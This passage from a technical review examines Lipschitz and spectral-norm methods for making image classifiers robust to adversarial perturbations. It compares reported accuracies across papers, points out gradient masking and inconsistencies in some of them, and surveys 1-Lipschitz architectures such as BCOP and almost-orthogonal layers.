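Adversarial training can mask gradients, so a penalty's equivalence to it does not guarantee robustness. Earlier results showed that networks trained on one-step FGSM images can lose all their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to Roth and colleagues, one-step training is weak for the related reason that a single forward and backward pass generally doesn't find the direction the network amplifies most. The Jacobian penalty could fail in the same way if it is run with too few iterations to reduce computation.

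### Spectral and Frobenius penalties

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, tested a similar penalty with only one power iteration. They add λσ(J(x)) to the loss, without squaring the norm. "Exact" means that the penalty targets the Jacobian's own norm, as Roth and colleagues' penalty already had, instead of the product of the layer norms. Power iteration still only estimates that norm. In a small convolutional network, their method was somewhat slower than a layer penalty for large batches but about a hundred times as fast as computing the norm exactly.

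During training, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's scores depend slightly on the other images in it. Johansson and colleagues hold these statistics fixed when computing the penalty, so that the penalty includes only each image's effect on its own scores.

Their experiments include a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. They estimate the squared norm with a method from Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's 2019 work on Jacobian regularization. The method picks a random unit vector in score space, backpropagates it through the network, and multiplies the squared length of the result by the number of classes. For a Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 10 and (0, 1) gives 2. The average over all directions is 6, the correct squared Frobenius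 norm. One backward pass gives an unbiased estimate without searching for the worst direction.

Roth and colleagues expected a Frobenius penalty to defend less well against ℓ2 attacks than a spectral norm penalty, because it also penalizes directions an attacker would not choose. But with ten classes, the Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, so its Frobenius norm is at most √10 (about 3.16) times its spectral norm.

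Johansson and colleagues found almost no difference in clean accuracy. They used a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. These are the averages over five runs, in per cent:

| Regularization | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 90.20 | 96.61 | 91.10 |
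| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 90.21 | 96.39 | 91.00 |
| Spectral norms of the layers | 89.37 | 95.72 | 90.66 |
| Weight decay | 89.94 | 95.58 | 90.64 |
| None | 88.59 | 94.36 | 90.35 |

The attacks targeted only the KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255. They were PGD, a version of PGD that maximizes the change in the predicted probabilities, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The spectral penalty did best on KMNIST under both versions of PGD, but no method was best overall. Every method except weight decay came first in at least one combination of dataset and attack.

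The layer penalty did about as well as the Jacobian penalties here, although it had failed in Roth and colleagues' comparison. The results probably differ because the two studies set the strength of the penalties differently. Johansson and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest loss on clean validation images, and their Jacobian penalties raised clean accuracy. Roth and colleagues increased the penalty until the seven-layer network had lost about nine points of clean accuracy. A penalty mild enough to improve clean accuracy may be too weak to protect the network well against adversarial images.

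Johansson and colleagues also question whether these penalties work by moving the decision boundary away from the images. They sampled random points on spheres of different sizes around each validation image and recorded the radius of the smallest sphere on which the network gave a sampled point a different label. On KMNIST, all the regularizers gave similar distances but different accuracy under attack, and weight decay gave large distances but poor protection. They suggest that the shape of the loss also matters, because a smooth loss with large gradients makes adversarial images easier to find.

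Random sampling is a poor way to measure the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from an image with 784 pixels, a typical random direction towards it reaches it only after about 28r or more. The smallest distance found over many samples is closer to r but still much too large. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the shortest distance, which by definition determines whether a perturbation within an ℓ2 budget can succeed. If two networks have the same true distances but one resists PGD better because its loss is harder to maximize, that network's advantage is gradient masking, not robustness.

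### Penalizing random neighbours

Penalizing the network's sensitivity in a random direction takes less computation than searching for the worst direction. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) use this penalty in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* to train a network φ that converts each image into a short list of features. Their classifier has one prototype image per class and assigns each image to the class whose prototype has the nearest features.

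If the features move by a distance r, their distance to the correct prototype can rise by at most r and their distance to a wrong one can fall by at most r. The label therefore stays correct as long as r is less than half the difference between the two distances. If φ stretches no perturbation of the image by more than a factor of L, dividing half the difference by L gives a radius within which no perturbation of the image can change the label. For example, feature distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and an L of 0.032 would guarantee a radius of about 3.1.

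To encourage a small L, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y, and penalize the amount by which the pair exceeds the bound:

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

Computing the penalty takes one more forward pass per batch, but training often fails to meet the requested bound of 0.032, even on the sampled pairs. The table shows how the result depends on the penalty's weight λ. Imagenette contains images from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here resized to 64 × 64 pixels.

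| Dataset | λ | Pairs that violate the bound | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

Khan and colleagues used λ = 10 in their main tests and state that the result is not a certificate. The violation rates understate the problem, because a random direction is almost never close to the one the network stretches most. If φ is roughly linear over the noise, its average stretch in random directions is at most its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 64 features, an average stretch of 0.081 implies a Frobenius norm of at least 4.5 and a spectral norm of at least 0.56, more than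 17 times the requested bound. On MNIST, where the average stretch is within the bound, the same calculation gives a spectral norm of at least 0.2, six times the bound.

For the same reason, we can conclude little from their finding that bounds of about 0.7 and above had almost no effect on training. They infer that ordinary training already keeps the stretch below that level, but the sampled pairs show this only for random noise, not for the perturbations an attacker would choose.

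The penalty helped on MNIST. Under 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while all the networks trained without it fell to nearly zero. The average ℓ2 perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 conflicts. The prototype classifier with the penalty was the most accurate under PGD, but the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.194 with or without the penalty, well under half the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Khan and colleagues also tested two linear classifiers on the same features. They report in their results that the penalty clearly helped both at small budgets on CIFAR-10, but in their discussion that it helped neither.

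The prototype classifier was often more robust than the linear ones even without the penalty, so part of its advantage comes from how it makes decisions. Part could also come from the test, since the attacks on the prototype classifier used a different loss from those on the linear classifiers. Khan and colleagues ran each attack from a single random start and left AutoAttack to future work.

They also describe an error in their early experiments that could occur with any penalty of this kind. They had the attacker maximize the full training loss, including the Lipschitz term. That term hindered the search for adversarial images, so the network appeared much more robust than it was. An attacker has no reason to include the defender's penalty, so a test should maximize only a loss that measures misclassification.

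## Norm control added to adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by a 15-step attack. Under that attack, the network classified 99% of the training images correctly but only 50% of the test images. To reduce this overfitting, they proposed adding norm control to adversarial training, which would help the resulting robustness carry over to new images.

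Limiting the layers' operator norms could plausibly add to the benefit of adversarial training, because the limit applies to every input, whereas adversarial training, like Roth and colleagues' Jacobian penalty, acts mainly at the training images.

### The generalization bound

Farnia and colleagues count a training image as an error unless, after the attack, the correct class leads every other class by more than a margin γ. They prove that the attacked error rate on new images is, with high probability, at most this training error plus a capacity term. For a one-step ℓ2 attack with budget ε, the main part of the capacity term is proportional to

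(d(B + ε)/γ) · √(h log(dh) · Φ/n), where Φ = P² · (1 + (ε/κ) · P · S)² · R

In this bound, d is the number of layers, h the number of units in each layer, n the number of training images, and B the largest length of an image. P is the product of the layers' spectral norms. S is the sum of these products for the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on. R is the sum over layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and κ is the smallest length the loss gradient can have.

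The proof adds random noise to the weights. If the scores hardly change, the exact values of the weights do not matter much, so the network cannot have stored much detail about individual training images. Smaller spectral norms let a network tolerate more noise. When there is an attacker, noise in the weights also changes the gradient and therefore the perturbation the attacker chooses. The factor containing ε/κ accounts for that effect. In a five-layer network, P · S is 1,984 if all the spectral norms are 2 and 5 if they are all 1.

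The bound suggests what to regularize, but it is far too loose to predict accuracy. For a perceptron with one hidden layer of 512 units and both spectral norms equal to 1, the capacity term on CIFAR-10 is at least 49 with the constants from the proof, even without an attacker, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The adversarial versions of the bound also assume a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

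### Forty-two combinations

The researchers capped the spectral norm of every layer and compared each network with an uncapped one, under ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. One kind used a single gradient step, another used 15 steps, and the third was Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM). WRM subtracts a multiple of the perturbation's squared length from the loss that the attacker maximizes, instead of setting a fixed limit on the perturbation's size.

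For each combination, they tried four to six caps and chose one using 500 validation images, which avoids the bias of choosing it on the test set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first without the cap and then with it. The adversarially trained networks were tested with the same kind of attack used in their training.

| Data and network | Ordinary training, clean images | One-step ℓ2 | 15-step ℓ2 | 15-step ℓ∞ | WRM |
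|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 79 → 79 | 54 → 63 | 50 → 62 | 44 → 54 | 61 → 65 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet with smooth activations | 79 → 79 | 52 → 60 | 53 → 61 | – | 60 → 60 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 85 → 86 | – | 53 → 58 | 48 → 56 | 66 → 67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 80 → 83 | – | 49 → 55 | 44 → 53 | 63 → 66 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 49 → 53 | 36 → 46 | 36 → 46 | – | 41 → 50 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 51 → 56 | 36 → 49 | 35 → 48 | – | 35 → 52 |
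| MNIST, network with smooth activations | 99 → 99 | 97 → 97 | 97 → 97 | – | 92 → 93 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 98 → 98 | 88 → 96 | 96 → 96 | – | 88 → 88 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98 → 98 | 91 → 96 | 96 → 97 | – | 88 → 90 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 93 → 93 | 76 → 83 | 78 → 81 | – | 83 → 84 |

In the remaining combination, AlexNet with a one-step ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 51% to 56%. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the paper reports gains of 9, 11 and 4 points under the one-step ℓ2, 15-step ℓ2 and WRM schemes, respectively. The 15-step ℓ2 gain appears to be 12 points in the table because the entries are rounded.

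Of the 32 adversarially trained pairs, 27 improved and five stayed the same. The average gain was 8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.7 on SVHN and 1.9 on MNIST, where most networks had little room to improve.

The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed in 19 of the 20 adversarially trained pairs on CIFAR-10, but a gap can narrow mostly because training accuracy falls. For example, Inception's gap under the ℓ∞ attack shrank by 44 points, from 50 to 6. Lower training accuracy accounted for 36 of those points and higher test accuracy for the other 8.

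Reduced overfitting does not explain every gain. In the MNIST perceptron with one hidden layer, the cap raised accuracy under attack from 88% to 100% on the training set and from 88% to 96% on the test set. Training and test accuracy were already equal without the cap, so the cap must have improved training itself. The same may apply to the one-step CIFAR-10 perceptron with two hidden layers, whose training accuracy rose from 57% to 66%.

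Farnia and colleagues also attacked AlexNet networks trained only on clean images. The cap made these more robust to all three attacks, but adversarial training helped more, and combining the two helped most.

### The budget on the usual pixel scale

Farnia and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2.44 on CIFAR-10, which probably corresponds to something near the usual 0.5. The budget is 5% of the average image length, so that length is about 48.8. An image standardized to mean 0 and variance 1 has a length equal to the square root of its number of values, which is 55.4 for a full CIFAR-10 image and 48.5 for a 28 × 28 crop. The budget is therefore consistent with standardized images cropped to 28 × 28.

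If the original pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the budget is between 0.49 and 0.61 on that scale. This is an estimate, because the paper doesn't give the pixel scale for the budget.

### Other regularizers

The uncapped networks had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization. Farnia and colleagues left these out because their theory does not cover them, but without them the baselines were unusually prone to overfitting. To check how much this mattered, they trained AlexNet with the 15-step ℓ2 attack and one regularizer at a time. The table gives attacked accuracy in per cent at the end of training:

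| Regularizer | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 |
| Batch normalization | 100 | 54 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 |
| Spectral normalization of the rearranged kernel | 100 | 55 |
| Spectral normalization of the true convolution | 92 | 60 |

Capping the true norm gains 5 points over weight decay, compared with 12 over no regularization. The comparison also favours the cap, because the cap was tuned but results are reported for only one strength of weight decay and one dropout rate. With 500 validation images, the standard error of a 5-point difference is up to about 3 points.

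The two versions of spectral normalization are a cleaner comparison because both had a target norm of 1.6. Normalizing the rearranged kernel left the two convolutions with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and the network memorized the training images. Controlling the true norm instead added 5 points, although the looser limit was not tuned separately.

### Early stopping

Much of the remaining gain could come from a simpler change, which is to stop training sooner. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed attacked accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training. It typically peaked shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell while training accuracy kept rising. These are the PGD accuracies, in per cent, at the end of training and at the best point:

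| Data and budget | End of training | Best point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 21.4 | 28.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 5.7 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 6.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 14.5 | 37.3 | 22.8 |

Using the test images to choose when to stop training inflates the result slightly. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images instead, an 18-layer residual network reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at its best point on the test images.

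Under 15-step ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the spectral cap gained 10 points on AlexNet, 8 on Inception and 9 on ResNet. Early stopping gained 8.2 points in the same norm, so it might account for nearly all of that improvement. In ℓ2, the cap gained 5 to 12 points on the convolutional networks, compared with 2.7 from early stopping. However, the cap and early stopping results come from separate studies that used different networks, and a network with no other regularization may lose more by training too long. Separating the two effects requires a test that stops the capped and uncapped networks at their own best points.

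Early stopping has already explained another method's apparent advantage. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a reported PGD accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with plain adversarial training and early stopping, using the same architecture and 20-step attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

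Rice and colleagues did not test spectral norm control, but their results with other regularizers suggest that a spectral cap may add little to early stopping. On the 18-layer network, they tried weight decay, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and two ways of altering training images: cutout, which blanks out a patch, and mixup, which blends two images. With the best setting of each, accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%, below the 53.1% from early stopping alone. At their best points during training, the four methods reached 51.4% to 53.7%, so they hardly helped even when combined with early stopping.

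The exception was adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, which raised the best accuracy to 59.8%. Many of the leading networks on RobustBench train on millions of synthetic images, which probably leaves less overfitting for a norm limit to correct.

Rice and colleagues also found that wider residual networks reached higher accuracy at their best points in training, although all of them overfitted. A capacity bound that grows with the number of units does not predict this gain in accuracy.

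### A penalty for vision transformers

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, added a norm penalty to vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then update every token with a weighted mixture of information from all of them. If the rows of X are the N tokens, the output of an attention layer is

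softmax(XW^Q (XW^K)ᵀ/√D) · XW^V

The matrices W^Q and W^K determine the weights of the mixture, W^V determines what each token contributes, and D is the width of these matrices' outputs. Because the formula multiplies tokens by one another, it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues therefore bound the constant for inputs within a distance δ of X:

N(N + 1) · (‖X‖_F + δ)² · (‖W^V‖ ‖W^Q‖ ‖W^K‖ + ‖W^V‖)

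The researchers penalize the squared spectral norms of all three weight matrices in every attention layer, estimating them with one round of power iteration per update. The bound is very loose. With 64 tokens of 384 numbers each and an average squared value of 1, it is about 200 million for a single layer, even if all three norms are 1. The penalty also leaves out the fully connected layers between the attention layers, so it does not limit the whole network.

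All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The baselines had weight decay, mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. They were therefore more realistic than the unregularized networks of 2018. After adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these were the AutoAttack accuracies of four architectures, in per cent, without the penalty and then with it:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
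|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.3 → 48.8 | 26.1 → 22.8 | 64.4 → 62.0 |
| DeiT-S | 47.3 → 48.0 | 25.1 → 25.5 | 65.6 → 65.8 |
| ConViT-S | 35.2 → 36.9 | 12.3 → 14.2 | 60.2 → 65.4 |
| Swin-Ti | 43.8 → 42.2 | 21.4 → 21.2 | 69.4 → 71.8 |

The penalty helped in eight of these twelve comparisons and hurt in four. Only ConViT-S gained more than a point on every dataset, and its baseline was poor, with 63.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 82.7% for ViT-B. The Imagenette accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images and a standard error of about 2 points, so several of the changes on that dataset could be due to chance.

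Hu and colleagues report an average AutoAttack gain of 0.5 points over the best competing method across seven architectures. But seven of the 21 comparisons between ordinary and penalized transformers contain figures that cannot all be right. For example, the penalized ViT-S on CIFAR-10 has 31.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 47.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so accuracy under it should not be 15 points higher on the same network, images and budget. The penalty raised accuracy in nine of the 14 consistent comparisons and lowered it in five, with an average gain of 0.4 points across the 14.

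On ImageNet, the penalty raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT-B under 100-step PGD from 32.35% to 32.56%, which is within the sampling error for 50,000 test images. The penalty also made adversarial training steps take 2.5 times as long, whereas Farnia and colleagues' cap added only 5% to the time for AlexNet with the 15-step attack.

Without adversarial training, the penalty looked far more effective under a weak attack than under AutoAttack. ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.9% to 52.9% under two-step PGD, but only from 9.1% to 10.4% under AutoAttack. ConViT-S gained 19 points under two-step PGD but lost 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

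Three earlier designs that change the attention formula to control its Lipschitz constant did worse than the ordinary transformer. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B and adversarial training, their accuracy under AutoAttack was between 21.6% and 39.8%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary transformer. Hu and colleagues suggest that such strict constraints limit what the network can express.

### Removing small activations

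A method that modifies networks after training has larger reported gains on strong baselines. In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) pass images through a trained network once and record the largest activation at each chosen layer. They then set every activation below a small fraction of that maximum to zero. This takes only minutes because it involves no retraining.

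They applied it to three networks from RobustBench that were among the best at the time:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.25 → 93.20 | 70.69 → 71.70 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22 → 74.97 | 42.67 → 44.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.92 → 78.88 | 59.56 → 60.04 |

With a somewhat higher threshold, five older adversarially trained networks gained 0.9 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, and their clean accuracy also rose slightly. Early stopping does not confound these results, because the weights stay the same.

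However, the gains probably do not come from Lipschitz control. Chen and colleagues define a layer's "empirical Lipschitz constant" as the largest ratio of ‖Wx‖ to ‖x‖ over observed inputs x. This measures how much the layer amplifies the inputs, not the differences between them. The cut-off has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, an activation of 0.1 becomes 0 while one of 0.1001 is unchanged, so the difference between them grows about a thousandfold.

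Such jumps can also mask gradients. The results for one of the older networks, RST-AWP, fit this explanation. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, changed as follows when the threshold rose:

| Threshold as a share of the largest activation | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.25 | 60.04 | – | 58.98 |
| 1/256 | 88.82 | 60.96 | 66.03 | 61.84 |
| 1/128 | 89.50 | 62.76 | 69.24 | 68.24 |
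| 1/64 | 87.88 | 61.96 | 73.72 | 80.92 |

Between the lowest and highest thresholds, accuracy rose by 19 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack and by nearly 8 under PGD, but by only 1 under AutoAttack. Most of the increase under the two gradient attacks evidently came from the attacks becoming less effective rather than from the network becoming more robust. AutoAttack also relies partly on gradients, so it may have missed some adversarial images too.

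Chen and colleagues conclude that their method does not mask gradients. In their tests, PGD was stronger than the one-step attack, accuracy under PGD fell to zero as the budget grew, and adversarial images made for the original network worked less well than direct attacks. Their evidence does not support their further claim that black-box attacks do no better than white-box ones. They base it on the rise in accuracy under AutoAttack, which contains both kinds, but the combined accuracy does not show which attack succeeded on which image.

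A stronger test would run the modified network forwards but compute gradients as if the cut-off were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did with a smooth stand-in for thermometer encoding. The paper's checks do not include this test. A correction of 2 to 3 points, like those for the similar MeanSparse networks on RobustBench, would cancel most of the gains the paper reports.

The 71.70% on CIFAR-10 is 2 points below the best RobustBench entry of April 2026. Therefore, even if the gain is real, the experiment does not show whether the cut-off would improve the current top networks.

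## Networks whose norm is bounded by construction: proved and measured accuracy

The gains from adding norm control to adversarial training were all measured with attacks, so a better attack could reduce them. A 1-Lipschitz network is less exposed to that risk, because the gap between its top two scores gives a radius around each image within which the predicted class is guaranteed not to change.

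Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network gave its top class a lead of 10.2, but the lead fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a guaranteed radius of 0.24 for the same image, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

### Why dividing by the spectral norm is not enough

The simplest 1-Lipschitz network divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and uses ReLU units. Its guarantee is valid, but the network tends to be less accurate and to guarantee smaller radii. Li, Haque and colleagues (*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, 2019) attribute this to a problem that Anil and colleagues had already identified in fully connected networks. A gradient passing backwards through a layer whose norm is at most 1 can keep its length or shrink, but it cannot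 grow, so small losses accumulate from layer to layer.

The loss of gradient length across layers weakens the proof as well as the training. With L fixed at 1, the guaranteed radius is the gap divided by √2, and the gap can be wide only if the scores change quickly between the image and the boundary. Suppose an image lies 0.5 from the boundary and each of ten layers preserves 80% of the gradient's length. The scores then change at 11% of the maximum rate allowed, and the guaranteed radius is about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

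Spectral normalization shortens the gradient because it sets only the largest singular value to 1 and leaves the others smaller. ReLU shortens it further by blocking the part that reaches units that are off. If each ReLU layer blocks half of the gradient's squared length, 71% of the length remains after one layer and 3% after ten.

Li and colleagues avoid both losses. They make every linear layer orthogonal, with all singular values equal to 1, and replace ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts the values within each pair and is the smallest version of GroupSort. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs discards some perturbations, but if its rows are orthogonal and have length 1, it still preserves the length of every gradient passing backwards through it.

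### Building an orthogonal convolution

For a fully connected layer, training can adjust a free matrix A and convert it into an orthogonal one by repeating the Björck iteration:

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA))

This is the Parseval update with β = 0.5 instead of 0.0003. Each step replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Li and colleagues run 20 steps.

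A convolution needs more care, because its patches overlap and an orthogonal rearranged kernel does not make the whole layer orthogonal. Li and colleagues' method, block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), assembles the kernel from simple pieces that are each orthogonal. Let xᵢ be the list of channel values at position i in a row of pixels. One piece computes

yᵢ = Pxᵢ + (I − P)xᵢ₊₁

where P is a symmetric projection matrix, one that keeps the part of a vector in certain directions and removes the rest. With two channels and a P that keeps only the first, the piece leaves the first channel in place and shifts the second by one pixel. Other projections do the same to mixtures of channels.

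Such a piece preserves length because Pxᵢ and (I − P)xᵢ₊₁ are always perpendicular, so the squared length of yᵢ is the sum of their squared lengths. In a row that wraps around at the edges, each pixel contributes its P part to one output and the remainder to another, so the total squared length is unchanged. Padding with zeros instead can reduce this total but not increase it.

For a k × k kernel, BCOP chains k − 1 horizontal pieces, k − 1 vertical pieces and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels, or five matrices in all for a 3 × 3 kernel. These multiply out to a single ordinary kernel, so the finished layer is as fast as any other convolution. Training adjusts unconstrained matrices, the Björck iteration makes them orthogonal, and each projection is built from some columns of one of the resulting matrices.

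Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* that BCOP can represent only some orthogonal convolutions. They add that to reach every connected family of BCOP kernels with n channels, it needs a kernel with 2n channels, which has four times as many parameters. For 64 channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, this means keeping five 128 × 128 matrices orthogonal. These matrices have 81,920 entries in total, compared with 36,864 in an ordinary kernel.

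### Rescaling the columns

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, need no iteration. They divide column i of the weight matrix W by √dᵢ, where dᵢ is a sum of absolute entries in row i of WᵀW:

dᵢ = Σⱼ |(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ|

The result has a norm of at most 1. For any v, ‖Wv‖² is the sum of vᵢvⱼ(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ over all i and j. Since 2|vᵢvⱼ| is at most vᵢ² + vⱼ², that sum is at most Σᵢ dᵢvᵢ². Dividing column i of W by √dᵢ cancels the factor dᵢ, so the bound becomes ‖v‖².

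For the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), WᵀW has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), so its row sums are 6 and 4. Dividing the columns of W by the square roots of these sums, √6 and 2, gives a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.41. Spectral normalization gives 1 and 0.38. For their nonexpansive networks, Qian and Wegman divided the whole matrix by the square root of the largest sum, which here gives 0.93 and 0.36.

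If the columns of W are orthogonal, the method only rescales each one to length 1, and a square layer then loses no gradient. Prach and Lampert report that training ends with nearly orthogonal matrices, hence the name almost-orthogonal layers (AOL). For a convolution, the sum also runs over all relative shifts at which two copies of the kernel overlap. The 3 × 3 kernel of ones gives a sum of 81, so the method divides the kernel by √81 = 9, which is its exact norm. Prach and Lampert found certified accuracy similar to that of most methods available in 2022.

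### Designs since 2021

Singla and Feizi's layer uses the exponential of θ − θᵀ, with convolutions in place of matrix products. It approximates the exponential by the first terms of a series and recomputes them for every input, so a closer approximation makes the layer slower at test time.

In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) put the activation inside a residual layer:

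x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b)

This layer never stretches a perturbation, even though it adds its input back to its output and uses ReLU. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which a plain ReLU chain with a norm product of 1 cannot compute. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They also caution that the matching result for GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proved in ℓ∞, does not carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm most of these proofs use.

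Block reflector layers (2025) multiply the input by the matrix I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. This reverses the sign of the part of the input that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the input keeps its length. The convolutional version takes the Fourier transform of the image, applies a reflection at each frequency, and transforms the result back.

LipNeXt (2026), which its designers scaled to billions of parameters, enforces the orthogonality constraint in the optimizer. Each update takes a gradient step along the set of orthogonal matrices, then returns the weights exactly to that set. No one has found such an update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt instead rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts values by fixed amounts between neighbouring positions, and rotates the channels back. BCOP's building block has the same form when the shift moves only some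 of the rotated channels.

Comparisons between these designs often change the architecture too. Meunier and colleagues could not fit their layers into the same networks as the two leading rivals, so they compared whole networks. They also used another group's technique, which normalizes the last layer's weight vector for each class separately instead of normalizing the whole matrix. It greatly improved every method on CIFAR-100, so if only one design had used it, the gain could have been mistaken for an advantage of that design. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing time and the target radius. But they report that residual designs did well in a systematic comparison by Prach and colleagues (2024), and that no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

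### Rewarding the margin

Unless training pushes a 1-Lipschitz network towards wide gaps between class scores, its guarantees are correct but nearly useless. Li and colleagues used a hinge loss, which penalizes an image only while the correct class leads by less than 0.7071. A lead of that size guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training uses a smooth version of this, cross-entropy with a handicap for the correct class. Prach and Lampert extended it by dividing all the scores by a temperature t. With an offset m as the handicap, the loss becomes:

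loss = t · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y)

Here e_y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Setting m to √2·ε makes the target radius ε, so m is about 0.2 when ε is 36/255. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

The loss for block reflector networks reduces the reward for images whose lead already exceeds the target, so that the network's limited capacity goes to the others. Qian and Wegman's margin term instead keeps widening the lead on easy images. Limited capacity seems to be the main constraint. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which replaces MaxMin with a zigzag function, observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. Adversarially trained networks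 have more trouble generalizing. Farnia and colleagues' AlexNet, for example, reached 99% training accuracy.

### Results at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255

The table compares Li and colleagues' large BCOP network with 18-layer residual networks that Chiron and colleagues trained with orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort. Instead of using a temperature, Chiron and colleagues allow the whole network a Lipschitz constant of L, divided equally among its layers. Raising L has the same effect on the loss as lowering the temperature. Accuracies are in per cent, and all attacks are in ℓ2.

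| Network and year | Data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Attack and budget | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP, large (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 58.3 | PGD, 36/255 | 64.1 |
| L = 1 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 63.1 | 55.9 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 78.2 | 62.1 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 51.8 |
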